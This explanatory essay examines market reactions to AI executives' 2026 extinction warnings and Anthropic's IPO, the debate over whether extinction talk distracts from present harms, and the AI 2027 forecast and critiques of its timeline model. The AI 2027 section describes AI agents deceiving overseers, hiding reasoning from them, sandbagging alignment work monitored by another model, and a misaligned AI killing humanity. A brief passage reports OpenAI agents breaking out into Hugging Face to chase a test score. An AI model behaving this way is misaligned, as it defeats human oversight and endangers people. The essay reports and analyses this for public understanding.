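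The parts of the filing meant to attract investors are more revealing. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Anthropic presented the listing as a step towards reducing the risks and suggested it was the company best placed to deal with them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This is very close to Ng's imaginary sales pitch, and is good evidence that Anthropic thinks its reputation for safety is worth money.

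The argument that danger implies power is much harder to find. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, read the filing closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem. He concluded that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Anthropic's bankers presumably did not think that warnings of extinction would help sell shares.

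Admitting danger can also be expensive. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. An executive's public warnings are an obvious place to look for proof of what the company knew.

### What share prices did on 14 September 2026

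If investors take warnings about AI's dangers as a sign of its power, the warnings should raise the price of AI shares. Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk soon said they agreed. Investors had their first chance to react when stock markets opened on Monday.

| Share or index | Change at the close, 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
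| Intel | about −6% |
| Philadelphia index of chip companies | −5.9% |
| AMD | more than −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | −2% |
| S&P 500, an index of large American companies | −0.5% |
| Adobe, which makes design software | +5.3% |
| Three cybersecurity companies | +12% to +14% |

Most of these figures come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) and The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The gains for the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta come from dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

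Reports from earlier in the day showed larger falls. At their lowest, Nvidia was down 4.3% and AMD 6.5%, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Early reports also differed on the large companies that buy the chips. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), published by Fortune at 11:26 that morning, reported gains of almost 2% for Alphabet, 1.6% for Microsoft and about 1.4% for Meta. A Reuters report from early trading showed Meta down by more than 1.4%.

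Shares in at least one of Alphabet and Meta very probably ended 14 September higher. The S&P 500's communication services sector, in which both companies weigh heavily, rose 2.8% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). When both fell one day in June, they pulled the sector down more than 4%, according to The Standard's *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as megacap tech drags*. The same reasoning doesn't work for Microsoft's shares, because Microsoft belongs to the technology sector, which fell 1.7%.

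Luria told Fortune that the chip buyers might gain if AI progress slows. Nvidia would lose orders, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect the income from the ones they have. Amazon did something similar with its warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. Slower progress was also good news for software companies like Adobe, which had been losing value because investors expected AI to compete with them.

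This pattern makes sense if investors thought there was some chance of a real slowdown. It does not look like excitement about how powerful AI must be. The companies that gained most from fear were cybersecurity firms, which sell protection from the kind of attack Amodei had described.

### What an event study would add

A share can fall on the day of a warning for unrelated reasons. To account for this, economists calculate an abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return predicted from the whole market's movement that day. They base the prediction on how the share moved with the market over the previous several months. A study that does this for a particular piece of news is called an event study.

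If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the market, their predicted return on 14 September, when the market fell 0.5%, would be 2 × −0.5% = −1.0%. The actual return was −3.4%, so the abnormal return would be −3.4% − (−1.0%) = −2.4%.

If Nvidia's abnormal return typically varies by about 2 percentage points from day to day, a drop at least as large as this 2.4-point one would happen by chance on roughly one trading day in nine. Researchers normally want a move nearer twice the typical variation before they attribute it to the news. The doubling and the 2 points are invented to show the method, and a real study would estimate both from past prices. On the same assumption about doubling, the chip index had an abnormal return of −4.9%, which is harder to attribute to chance because an index averages out random movements in individual companies' shares.

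Two weeks later, Intel fell by 5.5% and AMD by 3.7% during a day's trading. NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%* attributed the falls to investors' worries about high share prices after a strong run. Falls of this size are fairly common in chip shares.

Comparing shares with the market removes only some of the effect of other news. On 14 September the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel, and traders saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its main interest rate that week. High interest rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including many AI companies. Still, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so general pessimism among investors can't explain why chipmakers did so badly.

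Some companies' shares also had company-specific causes for falling. Intel's had recently jumped more than 9% in one session, and some traders saw Monday's drop partly as a correction, according to International Business Times' *Intel Corporation Shares Slide 6.43% to $96.32*. SoftBank had been hoping for a large payout when OpenAI went public, and that weekend Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

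Even a perfect measurement for that day would be a poor test of the hype objection. Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, which goes much further than saying AI is dangerous. A slowdown could reduce chip sales, so even someone who thinks talk of danger normally raises AI valuations would expect a chipmaker to lose value.

Two of the companies giving the warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also still private, so they had no public share price to show how investors reacted that Monday. Musk, who had joined the call, runs two listed companies, SpaceX and Tesla, but AI is only part of each company's business. Nor can the fall in chip shares test the claim about regulatory capture, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic would gain at the expense of smaller rivals. The technology analyst Dan Ives expected roughly the reverse. He wrote that if the two leaders slowed down, Meta and other developers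 could use the time to catch up.

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell only 0.6% on 14 September. The reaction didn't last, or at least other news soon outweighed it. On 21 September the index reached a new high as Intel, AMD and Arm surged on enthusiasm for a new AI agent from Meta, according to *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026). In October it lost 4.5% in a week amid worries about Anthropic's sales and the debts of companies that rent out computing power, as Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Sees Best Day In Nearly A Month* reported.

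Anyone who picks a single day can find support for either side. Nvidia's value passed $1 trillion for the first time on 30 May 2023, the same day the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction. Investors were still reacting to a very strong sales forecast from the week before, so the timing does not prove that fear of AI helps sell chips.

A better study would collect many dates on which an executive said that AI could be catastrophic without asking anyone to slow down. It would leave out dates with earnings reports or new products and average the abnormal returns over the rest, so that the effects of unrelated news tended to cancel out. With 25 dates, the random variation in the average would be about a fifth of what it is for one day. The researchers would also have to decide when investors first learned of each warning, which is difficult for September 2026 because Jacob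 Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news several days before Amodei's essay.

### What became of the listings

Altman told Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO, and OpenAI put its listing off until 2027. He gave safety as the reason. The delay counts against the idea that the warnings were meant to sell shares, since OpenAI had no shares to sell to the public that autumn. But high interest rates and nervous investors would also have been good commercial reasons to wait.

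Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. The day after Amodei's essay came out, there were reports that the company had made a profit for the second quarter in a row. It had first hoped to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but it charged $83. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

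Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The $2 trillion valuation in headlines was based on the opening price. At the close, the company was worth closer to $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic, whose chief executive had spent the autumn warning about disaster, completed the largest share sale in history. The warnings didn't frighten investors away, but it is unclear whether they attracted any, because investors had other reasons to buy. Moran reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. One analyst suggested in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) that some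 buyers may have been afraid of missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

Burry's suspicion about slowing growth looks partly right. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% between the second and third quarters, from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considered a marked slowdown for the company. Most other companies would consider that fast growth, though, and few would need an excuse for it.

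The listing also showed the size of the financial interest that critics had been talking about. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times. Each 1% change in the share price changes the value of their combined stake by about $1.5 billion. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

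That promise will be easier to check than most statements about motives. If Anthropic delays a profitable model over a safety problem and its shares fall, the founders will have lost a great deal of money by acting on their stated beliefs. Because the shares now trade every day, researchers can also directly measure how Anthropic's market value changes when Amodei gives his next warning.

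## Does talk of extinction take attention from present harms?

According to the distraction objection, warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. The objection is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be right even if the executives who give them sincerely fear extinction and no company wants the distraction.

The objection that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms is a different claim depending on whose attention is meant. People can only worry about so much, newspapers have a limited number of reporters, funders have limited money, and legislators have limited time. Talk of extinction could use up one of these without affecting the others. For example, a voter might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while her representative spends the year on superintelligence, and a survey of voters would not detect the change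 in how the representative spends time.

Each claim is also about what would have happened without extinction warnings. Suppose funders spend $10 million on research into biased AI one year and $15 million the next. The warnings could still have distracted them if they would otherwise have spent $20 million.

### The case for present harms first

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo worried in *Nature* in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources from more useful work. Before ChatGPT was released, a humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

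The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became common in June 2023, just after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Timnit Gebru, known for her research on bias in AI, called the extinction story a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recount in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Others pointed to lost jobs and poor working conditions. A Nature editorial complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate and shutting other people out.

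These critics have a good reason to care about who gets noticed, because present harms often stay hidden until somebody investigates. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit journalists with helping to expose problems with COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending. They also mention a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. If editors move reporters from investigating present harms to writing about extinction, the next scandal may last longer.

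Extinction is also a larger harm than any present one, so an official who ranks dangers by the worst thing that could happen will always put eight billion deaths above one family's ruin, however unlikely the deaths are.

Ball (2026) restated this objection in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in The New World on 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but he wants urgent laws against the harms he considers real, including fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who has said that claims about existential threats may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not.

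Ball also complains that the warnings misplace responsibility. Journalists wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had turned off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, but it is a different problem from distraction. People were paying attention to a real, recent harm, and the investigators who described the agents' behaviour also reported OpenAI's mistakes.

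### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes individuals less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

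Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. The second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth, the control group, read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

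Participants then judged how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

| Judgement about present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
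|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

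A low P-value means that a difference this large would rarely appear if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The adjusted P-values correct for this.

The only clear result in the table is a rise, whereas the objection implies a fall. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold for significance after the correction. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in Study 3, they found a small rise. Judging by its unadjusted P-value, the effect in that study plausibly lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any effect is probably small.

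The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3, both on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

Participants, including those who had just read about catastrophe, rated present harms above existential ones on both capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says participants were "much more worried" about present risks. That goes a little beyond the ratings, because bias and misinformation are already happening, so people should rate them as likelier than extinction even if extinction frightens them more. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. This is odd if one of them could end humanity, and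 may mean that many people rated both near the top of the scale.

### What five headlines can't show

Participants in the experiments read five headlines and then answered questions. The experiments can't show whether hearing about extinction on the news every night for a month would wear down concern about other harms, or whether even the measured effects last until the next day. The participants were also volunteers from an online panel, and they answered two years before the Hugging Face breach.

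A bigger difficulty is that the questionnaire mentioned present harms. Someone who has stopped thinking about biased hiring software may still call it a serious problem when a researcher asks. The experiments therefore measured what people believe about present harms when reminded of them, but the objection is partly about whether people will be reminded at all.

Research on climate change suggests that attention and worry don't always change together. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked both during the COVID-19 pandemic among people in six cities in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) offers some contrary evidence, as it found less fear and anxiety in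 tweets about climate change when COVID-19 was surging. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. What people post may reflect their attention as much as their private worries, so both results could be right.

If AI works the same way, people could stay just as worried about bias and still read and talk about it less during a month of extinction headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the objection. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

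### What the objection needs in order to succeed

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the objection as a formal argument about institutions. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. A further premise is that these effects take attention from present harms.

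For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it reduces attention to present harms. The objection holds only if the answer to all three is yes. They accept, for example, that executives are prominent in AI policy. But tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played down dangers, so executives' money and connections are enough to explain their prominence.

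Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction objection is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction could occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Much of their evidence comes from a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady. This shows that interest did not collapse, but not how much interest there would have been without the warnings, which is the comparison the objection depends on.

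### News coverage

Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles about AI's negative impacts, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles, compared with about 25% for economic risks, 13.6% for privacy, and 13.0% for discrimination and bias. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%.

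The sorting was rough, and the researchers dropped the categories that the model was worst at recognising. Even so, extinction could have dominated the coverage only if they had badly undercounted it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, also found that journalists concentrate on tangible harms to society, such as misuse and misinformation.

Counting articles doesn't measure their prominence, because a front-page story about extinction and a short item about a biased algorithm each count once. Averages over almost three years can also hide a few weeks of intense coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes research on British headlines from early 2023, which were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. Allaham and colleagues' data end almost two years before September 2026, when cable news covered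 the risk of extinction.

If present harms do lose space in the news, they may lose it to industry news rather than to extinction. In a 2018 study of British coverage, nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Covering a product launch takes time that a reporter could spend investigating a benefits scandal, just as covering extinction risk does.

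### Money and laws

Two of the best-known groups working on present harms raised more money after the warnings of spring 2023. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. The foundation also gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

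These grants make it unlikely that donors immediately abandoned present harms, but foundations often plan grants months ahead, so a slower change would not appear in figures from 2023. Work on present harms and work on extinction may also draw on different donors. A foundation that cares about civil rights might never have considered paying for research on superintelligence, and a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic preparedness.

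Policymakers have kept working on present harms too. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also point to California, where in 2024 the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed SB-1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader count, based on 684 US federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model classified the documents by the risks they cover.

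| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

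Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals, the row closest to the usual extinction argument. Someone who supports the objection could answer that dangerous capabilities and mass harm are also part of the catastrophe story, and each appears more often than discrimination. But those rows include attacks that people could carry out with today's AI, so they don't belong entirely to either present harms or the catastrophe story.

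The 2023 critics are right that lawmakers have neglected labour. Only 36 documents mention inequality or worse jobs, and only seven of those include detailed measures. It is harder to blame talk of extinction for this, because lawmakers gave about as little attention to AI with its own goals. National security more plausibly drew attention away from labour, since 415 of the documents mention it. The count stops before the summer of 2026, so it can't show whether the breaches and warnings since then have changed what Congress focuses on.

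### Allies and rivals

Many people reply that attention to either worry helps with the other. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both, since the same regulators will have to deal with them. A rule that lets outside auditors inspect a model could help them find both bias and dangerous hacking skills, and protection for whistleblowers helps employees report either.

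Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore p(doom) estimates, has publicly said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate. Some people who worry about extinction now make the opposite complaint, that the Trump administration's dislike of AI ethics has made it suspicious of anything called "safety".

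Price also objects to how quickly Nature dismissed the danger, because he thinks even a small chance of such a great disaster should be taken seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers at Thiokol, the company that supplied seals for its booster rockets, gave in to pressure from NASA and overruled their own engineers' warnings. His argument is a good reason to keep some attention on extinction, but it doesn't establish how much a government should take from other problems. Proof that the warnings use up legislators' time wouldn't settle that either, because whether someone thinks the time was well spent depends on whether they put the risk at 10% or consider it negligible.

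Extinction risk and present harms clearly competed for time at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with harms to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it still left bias researchers with one session at the summit when they might have had two.

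Present harms and extinction risk can also compete for research funding. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which could help with present harms but might do nothing to stop a superintelligence from pursuing its own goals. A funder with one grant to give would have to choose between that work and research on extinction risk.

More money wouldn't resolve every conflict. Limiting who can download powerful models might keep them away from someone planning an attack, but it would also leave more power with the few companies that own them. Many people who work on present harms already think those companies have too much.

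## What does AI 2027 forecast, and how has it held up?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes when AI could cause human extinction and what would lead up to it, which most people who warn about extinction don't do. The scenario, published in April 2025, runs month by month from AI agents that bungle simple errands to a decision in October 2027 about whether to keep using a system that may be deceiving its makers. In one ending, AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, people survive and begin to settle the solar system.

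Daniel Kokotajlo led AI 2027. He had written internal reports at OpenAI on how the race to human-level AI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". It got many things wrong, but it predicted sweeping controls on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

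Kokotajlo's co-authors included Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record in competitions; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the others' material as a story. He explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that he was a part-time volunteer.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and the draft was scrapped and restarted many times. The extinction ending was written first, and the hopeful one was added afterward. Five supplements give the reasoning about when AI will automate coding, how fast progress would go after that, how much computing power companies will have, what goals AI systems might develop, and how well companies can guard their models against theft.

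In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said that AI 2027 was meant to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail gives people something to check, but also makes the whole story less likely to come true. A reader can therefore find the story useful and still be almost certain that events won't follow it exactly.

### The story up to October 2027

The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. In 2025 its agents are unreliable, but it focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 is helping its researchers improve their methods 50% faster. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, responds by bringing its best researchers together in a single project led by the fictional company DeepCent.

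In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into other computers and keep copies of itself running there if it escaped. OpenBrain doesn't release it to the public, but Chinese spies steal it in February.

In March Agent-3 becomes better at coding than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Agent-3 also stops writing out its reasoning in English and instead passes long strings of numbers back to itself. These hold far more information, but people can't read them. As training goes on, people catch it lying less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

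In the scenario, Agent-4 arrives in September. Its training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and has rewarded honesty only where OpenBrain could check the answers. As a result, its goals are to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats its developers' rules as an annoyance. It acts loyal instead of trying to escape, because that serves its goals better. OpenBrain has given it the job of designing its successor, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

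OpenBrain discovers the plan through Agent-3, which it still uses as a monitor. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do them badly on purpose. OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate a memo about this and other warning signs. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it very plausible that a real company would miss such signs.

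A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. By then DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to vote on whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story splits into two versions at this point.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within months. In 2028 it persuades the American military to let it build new weapons, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up zones where robots build factories that make more robots.

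In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a single system that is supposed to serve everyone, but the AIs design it to serve themselves. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, the system infects most of them with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds less capable models that reason in readable English and uses them to work out how to align more capable ones.

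The slowdown erases OpenBrain's lead, so the president makes rival American companies sell it most of their computing power. By April 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, and that AI makes a deal with China's misaligned AI. Disease and poverty mostly disappear, but a small committee controls the AI that runs the world. AI 2027 says this ending is not a recommendation.

MIRI, which expects extinction by default, has said that the story runs too smoothly. Each new system arrives on time and does roughly what the plot needs. Real events have already been less orderly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought a misaligned AI probably wouldn't break out of its data centre, because people would eventually notice and it would lose more than it gained by escaping. OpenAI's agents did break out in July 2026, in pursuit of a test score, 14 months before the researchers in the story write their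 memo. A forecast built from trends tends to look smooth because nobody can predict when an accident will happen.

### How research speeds itself up

The story moves so fast because of recursive self-improvement. AI 2027 measures its effect with a progress multiplier, the speed of research on AI methods with AI's help divided by its speed without that help.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
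|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies working as a large organisation | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |

With a multiplier of 3, research that would have taken twelve months takes four. But better methods account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from added computing power, which still grows at its usual rate. Overall progress is then about (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 times as fast as normal, so a year's worth takes about six months.

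The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. The superhuman coders in the story have to share a limited number of chips, so even a huge workforce of them raises the multiplier only to 4.

A high multiplier also can't last forever. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 normally halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but it might halve only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements.

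AI 2027 dates the steps after superhuman coding by estimating how long people alone would need for each one, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. For example, work that would take people ten years would take six months if AI made it 20 times faster. In the race ending, OpenBrain gets from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 says that year's progress could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

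### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

The AI 2027 forecast depends on when the first superhuman coder arrives. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It estimates the arrival date in two ways.

The simpler method uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates this by timing people on a set of mostly software tasks and giving the same tasks to the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic required an 80% success rate instead, which cut that model's horizon to 15 minutes.

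METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster after 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

Ten years is about 20,000 working hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, so growing from 15 minutes to ten years takes a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take 73 months, until spring 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The same doublings would then take 37 months, until spring 2028. Lifland gave each curve a 45% chance and left 10% for a slowdown. The full model also adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts time because AI would speed up the research along the way.

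The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared models with people. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for everything the test leaves out, such as working on very large programs. The method relies heavily on judgement. Jurkovic thought AI would need another 3 months to learn to work without ready-made feedback, Lifland thought 6, and professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch thought 18. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* sets out FutureSearch's case that a system could do extremely well on RE-Bench and still be far from replacing engineers.

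A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people who list the abilities AI still lacks usually discover more once AI has acquired those on the list. The reply was that earlier tests had been much further from real research. That is true of chess, which people once thought would require general intelligence, but the new list could still be incomplete.

### What titotal found in the model

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He had planned to wait for the predictions to fail, but the scenario kept gaining readers, so he went through the code.

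He mainly criticized the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. After that, the formula gives meaningless results, such as a negative number with an imaginary part for 2030.

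The starting point hardly affects the date such a curve predicts. An AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the job required a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the AI 2027 simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

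titotal accepts that a curve can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years. But he wanted strong evidence for this one and found very little. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two days. titotal suspects the opposite for long projects, because an amateur with good tutorials can often get through a week's programming, while a year's project needs someone with experience. Language models also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

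He also objected that the original model treated the 10% figure as certain, although few other numbers affect the result as much. The write-up also argued that progress was faster because companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this implies slower progress. If companies held older models longer before release, the time between training one model and the next was longer than their release dates suggest.

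Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out and agreed to remove that argument. He had already revised the model in May 2025, adding uncertainty about the 10%. His median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 under the first method and from 2028 to 2030 under the second. Lifland and his coauthors defended publishing a flawed model, saying it showed where their dates came from and let people like titotal find the mistakes.

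Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's critique, and its writer had set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero when he ran the simulation himself. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomes the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

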